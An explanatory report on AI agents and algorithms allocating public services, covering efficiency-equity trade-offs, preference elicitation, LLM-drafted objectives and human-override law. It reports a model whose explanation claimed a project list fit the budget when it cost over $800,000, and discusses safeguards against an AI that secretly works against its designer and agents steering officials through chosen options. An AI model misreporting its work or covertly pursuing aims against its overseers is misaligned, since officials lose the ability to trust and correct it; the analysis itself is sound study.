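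An agency can run a better test itself in an afternoon by giving the agent the same scheduling task many times and stating a priority in only half the runs. If the agent asks in 90 of 100 runs without a priority and 5 of 100 runs with one, it is responding to the missing priority. If it asks in 90 of 100 runs either way, it is asking regardless of whether a priority is missing, and staff will soon stop reading its questions. The test should also include gaps that are harder to spot, such as "give each district its fair share", because an agent that asks about an obviously missing number may not ask about a word like "fair" that seems to have a meaning.

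### Limiting the agent's discretion in advance

A public body can also reduce the agent's need to ask questions by deciding beforehand how much the agent may choose. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models this for a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Each person helped counts as plus one, each person harmed as minus one, and each untreated person as zero. The system's designer knows what proportion of each group would benefit, but not which individuals. An AI system may be able to identify them, but it might secretly be working against the designer.

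As a safeguard, the designer can fix the proportion of each group that gets the treatment, so that the AI system chooses only which members of each group get it. The designer can also limit the information the system receives, so that it cannot single out the people whom the treatment would harm.

Suppose treatment would help 400 people in a group of 900 and harm the other 500. There are 400 places, and the system that allocates them has full information about who would benefit. If the system shares the designer's aim, it treats the 400 people who would benefit and scores 400. If it is hostile, it treats 400 people who would be harmed and scores −400. (Without the fixed number of places, it could harm all 500.) A cautious designer who gives the worst case a weight of five-eighths and the best case three-eighths would value this arrangement at −100, which is worse than the score of 0 for treating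 nobody.

Now suppose the designer offers only 150 places and limits the information so that, in any set of people the system can pick out, at least a third would benefit. In the best case the system helps 150 people, and in the worst case it helps 50 and harms 100, for a score of −50. With the same weights the arrangement is worth 25, so the designer gains by delegating a little. The limit works because the system can still identify people who would certainly benefit, but not people who would certainly be harmed.

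Fudenberg and Liang also work out which decisions to delegate first. Their example has three age groups, in which the treatment helps 44% of people aged 18–39, 70% of those aged 40–75 and 10% of those over 75. As the designer worries more about the worst case, they should stop relying on the system first for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest. Treating none of the over-75s is already right for nine in ten of them, so the system can improve little on that rule. In the youngest group, treating nobody is wrong for 44% and treating everybody is wrong for 56%, so the system could improve a lot on either rule.

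For the vans, the first safeguard would mean fixing the hours for each district, say 50 each, and letting the agent choose passengers within them. The authority would then have chosen between A and B before the agent opened any bookings, and an auditor could check the allocation by counting hours. The second safeguard might suit a housing service that puts vulnerable households first. Forecasts of a return to homelessness shifted most models towards lower-risk households, so the service could leave those forecasts out of the file.

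The model is less useful for setting the quotas. Fudenberg and Liang study a system that may have the wrong aim, whereas a system with a specification gap hasn't been given a complete one. The designer in their model already knows what counts as success and adds up the results across groups without giving any group priority. Treating one group also doesn't use up anything another group needs, so the conflict between districts A and B never arises.

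A quota also leaves the agent some choice about whom to serve within each group. If 50 hours are reserved for district B with no further instruction, the agent could use them all on passengers near the depot, who take the least time to collect, and never send a van to the farms at the far end of the district.

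## How can an agent show officials the choice they face?

An agent can get a much more useful answer from a busy manager by showing a few possible timetables, what each one costs and who loses by it. If it only asks "Should the vans favour efficiency or equity?", the manager may write back "a bit of both", and the agent still won't know whether district B should get 40 trips a week or 280.

### Preparing the question

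The agent first has to notice that there is a choice. It can check by working out the allocation under two or three aims, such as providing the most trips and getting the best result for the worse-served district, and comparing who gets a ride under each. If the same people get rides, the agent can go ahead. It should repeat the check using another measure, such as medical trips, because two aims can agree on one measure and differ on another.

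If the answers differ, the agent computes several points on the efficiency-equity frontier, including both ends. It should find them with an optimiser rather than its own reasoning, since the models that played mayor chose allocations well inside the frontier. Officials who see only wasteful options will overestimate how much efficiency they must give up for fairness.

The agent should next give the exchange rate in units the official already uses. A manager can weigh "each extra trip in B means 2.5 fewer trips in A", but not "α = 1". The rate can change along the frontier. If residents of A wanted only 600 trips, the first 40 hours given to B would take no trips from A, and after that each extra trip in B would mean 2.5 fewer in A. The agent should therefore give the rate for each move between neighbouring options, because an average would hide that B can gain some trips without A losing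 any.

The agent then describes who would lose under each option, in more detail than "250 fewer trips in A". If it would free up capacity by cutting evening trips, people who work during the day would lose out, and the manager may want to protect them.

The agent also has to say what it will do if nobody answers, when it will start and how long it will continue. Finally, it records who decided, what information they saw and what would prompt a review. Priorities change, and *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) notes that designers of automated public health systems have to encode them again each time. Without a record, nobody can tell whether an old timetable reflects a decision that still stands.

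### A memo for the two districts

Suppose the vans currently spend 75 hours a week in A and 25 in B, and that one trip in ten in A and three in four in B are medical. The agent could send this:

> **To the transport manager**
>
> Please decide by noon on Thursday how to divide the vans' 100 hours a week between districts A and B, or pass this on if it is a matter for the authority's board. The agent has been told only to run the service "efficiently and fairly", and every timetable below could fit that instruction. Moving an hour from A to B loses ten trips in A and gains an average of four in B, so each extra trip in B means 2.5 fewer in A. In a bad week B gains only three trips an hour, and each means 3.3 fewer in A. The table shows four options, but any other division is possible. Giving B every hour would provide the most medical trips, 300, and leave A without a van. If nobody replies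 by the deadline, the agent will keep the present timetable for one more week, which will not count as a decision, and ask the deputy manager. The agent will record who decided, the date, this table and any reason given. It will ask again on 30 June, or sooner if the fleet changes by more than ten hours a week or if each extra trip in B means more than three fewer in A for four weeks running.
>
> | Hours in A and B | Trips in A | Trips in B | All trips | Medical trips | Who loses, compared with now |
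> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | 100 and 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | B loses its whole service, 100 trips |
> | 75 and 25 (now) | 750 | 100 | 850 | 150 | Nobody, but most requests from B are still refused |
> | 50 and 50 | 500 | 200 | 700 | 200 | A loses 250 trips, about 25 of them medical |
> | 29 and 71 | 286 | 286 | 571 | 243 | A loses 464 trips, about 46 of them medical |

The manager can answer in one line, with a percentage that a transit board can vote on. The column for medical trips matters because the timetables get better by that measure from top to bottom, even though they get worse when judged by all trips. If the agent left out either column, every number in the memo would still be correct, but the manager would probably choose differently.

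No one seems to have published a trial of a memo like this. The closest study is *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 13 people who shape housing priorities in Los Angeles. The researchers showed each person the city's past allocation alongside two policies that an optimiser had produced from historical records. By the optimiser's estimates, either policy would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness. One policy gave racial groups the same chance of permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with services, and the other gave them the same chance of leaving homelessness.

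The officials liked the gains but disagreed about which kind of equality to pursue. One distrusted equal outcomes because the model had learned from records in which some groups might have received very little. Another objected to equal shares of housing because not everybody needs supportive housing. A general question about fairness might never have revealed this disagreement. However, none of the 13 officials had to make a decision, and the research team had chosen the two measures.

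One interviewee also worried that when a computer's output reaches caseworkers who are short of time, "you might find that it's a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". The agent's stopgap timetable could also become a rule, so the memo limits it to a week.

### Turning answers into weights

A manager who picks a row settles only one timetable. If the agent will face many similar choices, with different fleets and districts, it would help to know how much weight the manager gives each goal. The usual way to learn these weights is through pairwise comparisons, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options.

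In the van example, a few answers from the manager can narrow down α, the number that sets how strongly a welfare function favours whoever has less. If the manager prefers equal hours, with 500 trips in A and 200 in B, to the present 750 and 100, α must be above about 0.63. If the manager also prefers equal hours to equal trips, α must be below 2.

The next question should split the remaining range of α. Asking about 1,000 trips in A and none in B would add no information, because an official with any α above 0.63 would reject that option. Asking about 387 trips in A and 245 in B would split the range at about 1.33.

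Active preference elicitation automates the choice of which question to ask officials next. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a version developed after talks with policymakers at the Los Angeles homelessness authority, who found it hard to express their values in a form that a matching system could use. Officials can choose between two housing policies, but few could write down how much each feature of a policy matters to them. They also tire after about ten questions.

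The method describes each policy by its features, such as how many people leave homelessness and how evenly racial groups fare, and assumes that a person's score for a policy is a weighted sum of those features. It keeps track of every set of weights that fits the person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It then selects the next question that would lead to the best recommendation if the person gave the least informative answer.

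Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tried this on 193 online workers. They wrote 25 rules for giving out critical-care beds and simulated the results with British data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each rule, participants saw how many years of life it would save and each age group's chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Everyone answered ten questions chosen based on their earlier answers and ten chosen at random, in either order. The software used each set of answers to recommend a rule, and the participant chose between the two rules without knowing which set of questions had led to which.

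Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the rule from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the rule from the random ones. The adaptive method is better, but not by enough for an agency to skip the final comparison. The experiment also suggests that people differ too much for one standard set of weights, since 128 of the 193 answered the adaptive questions in a pattern that nobody else did. Most participants were under 40 and white, and their choices would not affect any patient.

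The weighted sum is a weakness because it cannot represent some preferences. If the features were just trips in A and trips in B, it could not describe a manager who likes equal hours best. It would favor giving every hour to B if the manager valued a trip there at more than 2.5 trips in A, and no hours if the manager valued it at less. The bed experiment partly avoided this problem by including measures of how unevenly a rule treated the age groups. But people often reason in ways that a sum does not capture. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidneys, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar devices, so a fact about a patient might count only beyond a certain point.

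Most public bodies also have to combine the views of several people. WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, was an early attempt to involve such people in designing an algorithm. The team worked with a nonprofit whose volunteers transport donated food to develop a matching algorithm, and asked the people involved how it should balance equity against efficiency. A longer drive, for instance, takes more of a volunteer's time but may reach people who have less to eat.

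The choice of how to combine officials' answers affects who gets what. Suppose three board members want A to have 100, 50 and 29 van-hours. The average is about 60 hours and the median is 50, a difference of 40 trips a week in B. An agent that took the average without telling the board would be making a decision the board could have made by vote.

### Language models that write the objective

Officials are more likely to state a goal in a sentence than to make 20 comparisons. Since 2024, Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues have used language models to turn such sentences into reward functions, the formulas an optimiser uses to score outcomes.

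*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first system. It used data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers but has too few health workers to phone everyone who stops listening. An official could type a request to favour a disadvantaged group. The language model then wrote several reward functions as code, a simulation showed who would benefit under each, and the model picked the one that seemed closest to the request.

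The system's weak point was choosing among the functions it had written. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the system on requests with two goals, such as favouring both older women and women with little education. The model sometimes chose a function that helped one group far more than the other, or one that was worse for both groups than another it had already written. A request to favour women on low incomes could also take calls away from highly educated women, whom the request had not mentioned.

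Verma and colleagues therefore took the final choice away from the model. The model still wrote 20 candidates, but separate software scored each one against every goal and combined the scores with a welfare function the user had selected, which could be the sum, the product or the minimum.

The researchers tested both systems in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls in each round. When asked to leave other groups' benefits alone, the original system no longer helped the favoured groups (−0.3%), while the new one raised their benefit by 15.4%. The new system's unintended effect on other groups was also about two-thirds smaller than when the request lacked that condition. The researchers had to invent the effect of a phone call because the real data contained too few calls to estimate it. Even so, the comparison is good evidence for letting a language model draft the options and a stated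 rule choose among them.

Another risk is that a newly written objective will replace the one an agency spent years refining. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) addresses this by keeping the old objective and adding a bonus for the people an official wants to favour. After each round, a language model compares the results with the previous round's and adjusts the bonus. In one example, the programme's main score falls from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of the favoured group rises from 22% to 27.5%.

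Officials never have to specify a trade-off weight in Xiong and Tambe's approach. This is a drawback for a public body, because the weight still exists and the language model is adjusting it, though Xiong and Tambe count it as an advantage. In the same example, each extra percentage point of coverage lowers the main score by about 0.3 points, which is what an official would need to know to make a decision. The agent could stop there and ask whether that loss is acceptable.

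### A guaranteed minimum in Ethiopia

The most developed system of this kind lets officials limit how much the language model may change. Ethiopia is upgrading basic health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it cannot afford to upgrade them all. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues worked on the problem with the country's health ministry and public health institute (*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, 2026).

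The software first picks the sites that bring the most people within a two-hour walk of a post. A language model then reads advice in ordinary prose and proposes how many posts each district should have, moving at most two at a time. The software chooses sites to match and reports the change in coverage, and the cycle repeats.

Officials have two dials, each running from 0 to 1. The first, a, sets the proportion of sites that must meet a coverage test. The second, b, sets how strict the test is: a site passes if it adds at least that fraction of what the best available site would add. Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan will cover at least

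1 − e^(−ab)

of the largest number of people that any plan could reach. With both dials at 1, that is 63%. If only half of the sites must pass the strictest test, it is 39%.

Officials can't learn much from guarantees this low about what they are giving up, since the actual plan may do far better. With the first dial at 0, the guarantee is 0%, and the researchers used that setting for their main comparison of ways to give the model feedback. Along with the guaranteed minimum, an agent using this method should report the coverage of the plan it proposes and how many fewer people it covers because of the advice.

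In tests on data from three regions, turning up the first dial generally increased coverage and reduced agreement with the advice. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Ethiopian experts, wrote all 20 pieces of advice, with deliberate contradictions. It also wrote the formula that scored how well each plan followed them. A smaller Gemini model did the allocating. The results therefore show that one Google model can follow another's advice, as measured by the advising model's own formula. It is still unknown whether a regional health officer would recognise their advice in the plan.

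Officials also need reliable figures for what each option delivers, and those figures can change after they have decided. Pardeshi and colleagues' method from February 2026 gives estimates of benefit a margin of error that stays valid however often someone checks them. The allocator still has to choose the welfare function beforehand.

An agent that checked an ordinary 95% margin every week would sooner or later get a false alarm and reopen the decision. A margin designed for repeated checks keeps the chance of ever getting one below 5%. The van agent could use such a margin to tell whether trips in district B have really become more expensive or the district has just had a bad month.

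### Guessing how people would vote

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget, a process called participatory budgeting. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested whether language models could turn such votes into a spending plan. The test used 24 small votes, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. Three open models had to choose the projects that would satisfy the most votes within the budget. The models were given every vote in one version and the votes written as prose in another. In a third, they were given only the voters' age, sex and education and had to infer the voters' preferences.

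Damle and Faltings compared the plans with a simple method that buys projects in order of votes per dollar. On average, the models' plans satisfied 67% as many votes as that method when the models were given the votes, 70% when the votes were described in prose and 68% when the models had to guess. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the plans were unusable, for example because they exceeded the budget. In one case, a model stopped after spending $137,000 of its $500,000. In another, the list cost more than $800,000 even though, according to the model's explanation, it had been cut to fit the budget.

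Damle and Faltings think the models' guessing is promising because it might help where votes are hard to collect. Another interpretation is that the models used the votes poorly when they had them. Newer models would surely handle the arithmetic better, and any of them could run the simple method as code.

Even more accurate guesses about residents' votes would not replace asking them. Residents whose votes a model has inferred from their age and education have had no say, and the count would miss those who disagree with most people like them. The study also can't show how the models would have treated a neighbourhood with few voters, because they were told to maximise total votes. The mismatched explanation is the most useful finding for an agent that writes memos, because the figures in a memo should come from the allocation the agent will actually carry out.

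### Forecasts can change the answer

The information an agent shows beside the options can change what people choose. In the experiment by Kube and colleagues, 458 people chose between homeless households. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either the facts about each household alone, or the facts with a label of low, medium or high for the risk of becoming homeless again within two years.

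Pokharel and colleagues report that the forecasts moved undecided people towards the lower-risk household and strengthened whichever leaning other people already had. On a housing board, the same forecast could therefore sway undecided members towards that household while deepening disagreement among the others.

Some such changes are justified. A board member who learns that a household would gain almost nothing from transitional housing has a good reason to reconsider. But a label such as "high risk" doesn't show how much a household would gain. If transitional housing would cut one household's risk from 80% to 75% and another's from 80% to 40%, both are high risk today, but only the second would benefit much.

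An agent can reduce the problem by giving the expected result of each service as a number. It can also ask officials for a priority before it shows them any forecast, because they cannot forget a forecast once they have seen it, then ask again afterwards and record both answers. No published study seems to have tested either safeguard with housing officials. But the experiment suggests that the two answers would sometimes differ, and a board would want to know that before turning either into a rule.

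### People change their minds

Preference elicitation assumes that people have settled preferences to report, but people in the kidney interviews often did not. Some changed their minds as they talked, and six of the 20 said they were unsure, in some cases because one more fact about a patient might have changed their decision. Keswani and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in which people sometimes gave different answers to the same moral scenario at different times.

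Some of this is noise, and Vayanos and colleagues' method allows for it by not ruling out a set of weights because of one slightly inconsistent answer. The bed experiment used that allowance and still did better than asking random questions, which is reasonable evidence that it works. The experiment also let participants say they had no preference. Nearly half did so at least once, although such answers made up only 9% of the total. If a form forces a choice every time, the agent will treat indifference as a preference.

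But Keswani and colleagues regard the changes of opinion as part of learning about a hard problem. If they are right, averaging a person's early and late answers would dilute the better-informed ones. It would make more sense to let officials discuss a few cases before asking for their answers, and to record their reasons too. The agent should also report a range when the answers don't support a single value. After two comparisons, for example, it should report that α is between 0.63 and 2, because the answers don't justify a more precise figure such as 1.3.

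The final check from the bed experiment is worth copying because many people rejected the rule that the adaptive questions had produced. After inferring a manager's weights, an agent should show its recommended timetable beside a different one and ask which the manager wants. Even a stable answer shows only what that manager thinks, and it gains authority from the public procedure behind it.

### Whoever draws up the list has influence

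An agent can steer a decision by choosing which options to show, even if all its numbers are accurate. Suppose it offers the van manager three timetables on the frontier, which give A 100, 90 or 80 hours and B 0, 40 or 80 trips. A manager who likes to compromise would pick the middle one, which gives B 40 trips. If the agent instead offers three other timetables on the frontier, which give A 60, 50 or 29 hours, the same manager would again pick the middle one, which gives B 200 trips.

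The simplest protection is for the authority to set the rule for drawing up the list before the agent knows the case. The authority could require both ends of the frontier, the current allocation and at least one point in between, and let the manager ask for any other. The agent could still influence which unit is used, so the authority should name the units as well.

Separating the drafting from the choosing, as Verma and colleagues did, also gives some protection. They prove that if every score is within about 10% of its true value, the selected candidate's welfare will be at most 19% below that of the best candidate. The guarantee covers only the candidates on the list. If the language model wrote 20 reward functions and none of them did much for older women, the welfare function could only select the best of those 20. Somebody has to check the list for missing options, and people who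 stand to lose are well placed to do it.

Adaptive questions raise a similar worry, because software that chooses each question based on the last answer could lead a person towards a conclusion. In the bed experiment, every question was worked out in advance for each of the roughly 29,500 sequences of answers that a participant could give before the last question. This was mainly so that nobody had to wait and so that delays would not reveal which questions were adaptive. A public body could publish a table of such questions before the first interview, and an auditor could then check that the agent had followed it with each official.

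## What do law and experience require of human control?

Showing officials their options achieves little if nobody has the authority to change the software's decisions. Australia removed that authority from the people who assess older citizens for home care, and debated through 2026 how much of it to restore. European and American rules generally require a person to be able to catch errors and bias, but they seldom require a public body to state how much total benefit it will give up for a fairer distribution.

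### A result no assessor could change

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services such as nursing and cleaning for older people who live at home. An assessor enters an applicant's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which the government launched in July 2024. According to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026), the tool then automatically produces a funding level and a priority level. The funding level determines how much help the person gets, and the priority level determines how soon they get it.

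The IAT is a fixed algorithm, like the formula Arkansas used for home care, not a language model agent. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report from the national audit office (ANAO), calls it "rules-based". According to HelloCare (2025), the health department also insists that the tool is not AI and points out that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the process.

Assessors could once adjust the tool's results. HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 explicitly allowed this and that the tool had buttons for it. The government later removed this power. According to a commentary in Aged Care Insite, it did so against expert advice, and Aged Care Guide reports that it did not consult providers or consumer advocates.

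The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method allocates it consistently and equitably. Equity here means allocating funding by need, with the same answers always producing the same share. This defence has some merit. Suppose packages cost $30,000 a year on average and assessors raise 300 people's packages by $10,000 each. With a fixed budget, the extra $3 million would have paid for 100 more packages. An assessor who sees one client struggling at home is unlikely to think of the 100 people who miss out, and a client with a generous assessor would get more than an identical client with a strict one.

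But this is a reason to control overrides rather than abolish them. The department could require written reasons, compare assessors with one another or set aside a fixed sum for exceptions. A standard method also treats two people alike if their answers match, even when one has a condition that the questions capture badly. Motor neurone disease is a plausible example because it can progress quickly, so an assessment of present needs may soon be out of date. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reports hundreds of complaints and concerns about the tool from assessors, families and advocacy groups.

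Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. Aged Care Insite notes that it combines 11 validated tools, each with its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of applicants. Some of the other 43% might still get the right funding, because a small mistake in one part may not change their funding level.

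Reviews of individual decisions provide a little more evidence. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 cases: reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 cases, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People with strong cases are more likely to seek a review and to persist with it, so the error rate among all applicants is probably much lower. But most cases ended without a ruling, so the process will also have missed some errors.

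### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the IAT unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public had too little information to understand how answers led to results.

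The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated income averaging to pursue welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. The commission had recommended plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

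The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results. The department could easily test this by giving them 100 anonymised assessments and checking whether they arrive at the same funding levels.

In its reply, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the funding algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reported that a Senate hearing had established that the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. Both accounts could be true, because a trial of the questions does not test the formula that turns answers into funding. The Ombudsman objected that both the tool and the law had changed since those trials, but did not examine whether the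 tool's results were clinically correct.

The remaining dispute is about who should be able to change a result, and when:

| Arrangement | Who can change a result | In which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of May 2025 | The assessor | When the result needs adjusting, for example to reflect the person's goals |
| Law at the time of the report | No assessor | None |
| Government's route, expected in January 2027 | The system governor, once an assessment organisation escalates the case | Exceptional circumstances |
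| Ombudsman's recommendation | The official with delegated power to decide | When a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |

The minister, Sam Rae, announced the government's route in July, saying it was for the "small number" of people whose circumstances do not fit the framework. The route moves decisions about exceptions from the person who met the applicant to the office of the system governor, the head of the health department, which has not met them. It may also be slow, because if assessors disagreed with 2% of 200,000 results a year, the office would receive 4,000 cases, or about 16 every working day.

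The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's broader recommendation, which would need legislation. Opposition parties and an independent senator had already introduced a bill to restore human override. The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

An override would fix only part of the problem. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and the co-payment structure as factors that may undermine the programme. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Letting assessors raise one person's funding would not shorten that queue.

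An override also would not settle how to divide the money. The cut-offs between funding levels determine whether Australia gives large packages to a few people with severe needs or small ones to many. The terms of reference in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) include co-payments, pricing, remote areas and First Nations communities. They do not explicitly mention how to split a limited budget between those two aims, although "any other related matters" could cover it.

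The case still matters for agents because a system that accepts no exceptions also collects no record of them. If assessors could log their disagreement, the department could count the entries by condition and district. Fifty entries about the same disease would suggest a fault in the rule, while unrelated entries might be ordinary differences of opinion. A language model agent has an advantage because it can read an assessor's notes and notice that a case does not fit the rule. That helps the applicant only if the agent's instructions allow it to report the case and somebody has the power to act on it.

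### South Africa's grant and the evidence applicants could not add

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, roughly $20, to working-age adults with almost no income. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and bank records. The regulations set an income limit of R624 a month and defined income so broadly that almost any bank deposit could count.

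Suppose an applicant with no income receives R700 from an aunt towards a funeral. The check finds more than R624, so the agency refuses the grant. The applicant could appeal, but could not submit new evidence, such as a message from the aunt, and the appeal would review the same data that had produced the mistake.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and the campaign #PayTheGrants. The court held that the online-only application, bank checks, broad definition of income and limits on appeals were unlawful. The government sought leave to appeal, which ordinarily suspends a court's order in South Africa.

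The software in this case may have worked as the regulations required. An official who reviewed each refusal for errors would have found that the R700 had arrived and was above the limit. The court could go beyond checking for errors because South Africa's constitution includes a right to social assistance. It also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. Few reviewers inside an agency could issue such an order, which concerns both how much the state gives its poorest people and how accurately it identifies them.

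### When a human check works

The power to override a system does little good if staff don't use it. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, based on a computer-assisted interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little. Job-centre staff were allowed to change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Staff were short of time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

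The low rate alone does not prove that staff were careless, since they would also have changed few results if the profiles had been nearly always right. Better evidence comes from a county in Pennsylvania, where staff who answer a child-protection hotline see a risk score before deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though ignoring some scores required a supervisor's approval.

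The hotline staff had their own information, including the caller's account and the family's records. A housing officer who sees only an agent's summary is much less able to check the agent's work, because the officer can't consider facts the summary omits. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. Green warned that requiring oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable. The Pennsylvania result suggests that Green's conclusion is too sweeping for staff who have independent information, but it fits an office where a caseworker has two minutes for each file.

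An agency can measure whether its staff catch wrong recommendations. It could add 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to 1,000 practice cases and count how many the staff correct. If they correct 45, their review is worth having, but if they correct only five, the agency needs to give them more time or better information before it relies on their review.

Even a careful reviewer who reads one case at a time will miss a bad balance between efficiency and equity. When the dial-a-ride agent refuses every villager, each refusal looks sensible on its own, and the reviewer would see the problem only in the week's totals. An authority therefore needs someone to review the overall distribution regularly, as well as someone to review individual cases.

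Public opinion is a reason to keep people involved, but it isn't evidence that their involvement works. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people disliked machines making moral decisions, including medical and legal ones, even when the outcome was good. They objected less when a machine only gave advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. Those participants were making forecasts rather than waiting for a home or a benefit, so the finding may not apply to public allocation. If it does, a human check with almost no power could make an allocation more acceptable without making it better.

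### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. They include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing or withdrawing those benefits. They also include setting priorities for emergency dispatch and triaging emergency patients. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An agent that ranks benefit applicants by their personal circumstances could therefore rarely qualify for the exemption.

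The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias and design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An arrangement like Australia's, in which the people closest to the case could not change a result, would be hard to reconcile with these duties if the Act applied. The Act might not apply, because its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A fixed formula could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a language model agent doing the same job.

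These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and triage. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply. Many authorities will therefore choose and configure their first agents before the duties apply.

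The Act also requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. A transit or housing authority could complete the assessment without deciding how many trips or homes to give up for a fairer distribution.

A requirement on technical documentation comes closer, because the developer must record what the system is "designed to optimise for" and how much its parameters matter. For an optimiser that schedules vans, this would mean writing down "maximise trips, with at least four to the villages". But the documentation is for regulators rather than the public, and a company usually writes it rather than an elected board. The developer of a general-purpose language model agent may not even know what the agent will optimise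 for, because the manager supplies the aim later in a prompt.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the last of these. The UK loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most such decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

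Article 22 can apply to a decision even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, but the same reasoning could apply to a housing officer who nearly always follows an agent's ranking. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers an agent that only decides which application a caseworker opens first, because a human eventually decides every case.

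The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that the explanation must be intelligible and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A housing applicant might learn, for example, that another year on the waiting list would have secured a home. This could help the applicant challenge a mistake, but it does not show how many families the authority passed over to house single adults, or why the authority thought that was right.

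### What American federal rules require

US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its examples include effects on access to critical government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including on civil rights. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to bring their systems into compliance or stop using them, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

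The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit. An agency could meet that requirement by writing "faster decisions for applicants", without saying which applicants should come first. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies. Most of the American systems that affect food assistance and Medicaid belong to states, so it does not cover the tools in Michigan and Nevada.

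An older federal law requires states to use staff hired under merit-system standards, in practice civil servants, to certify that households are eligible for food assistance through SNAP. This keeps a public employee responsible for each eligibility decision. Apart from setting deadlines, the law doesn't govern the order in which an agent gives that employee cases.

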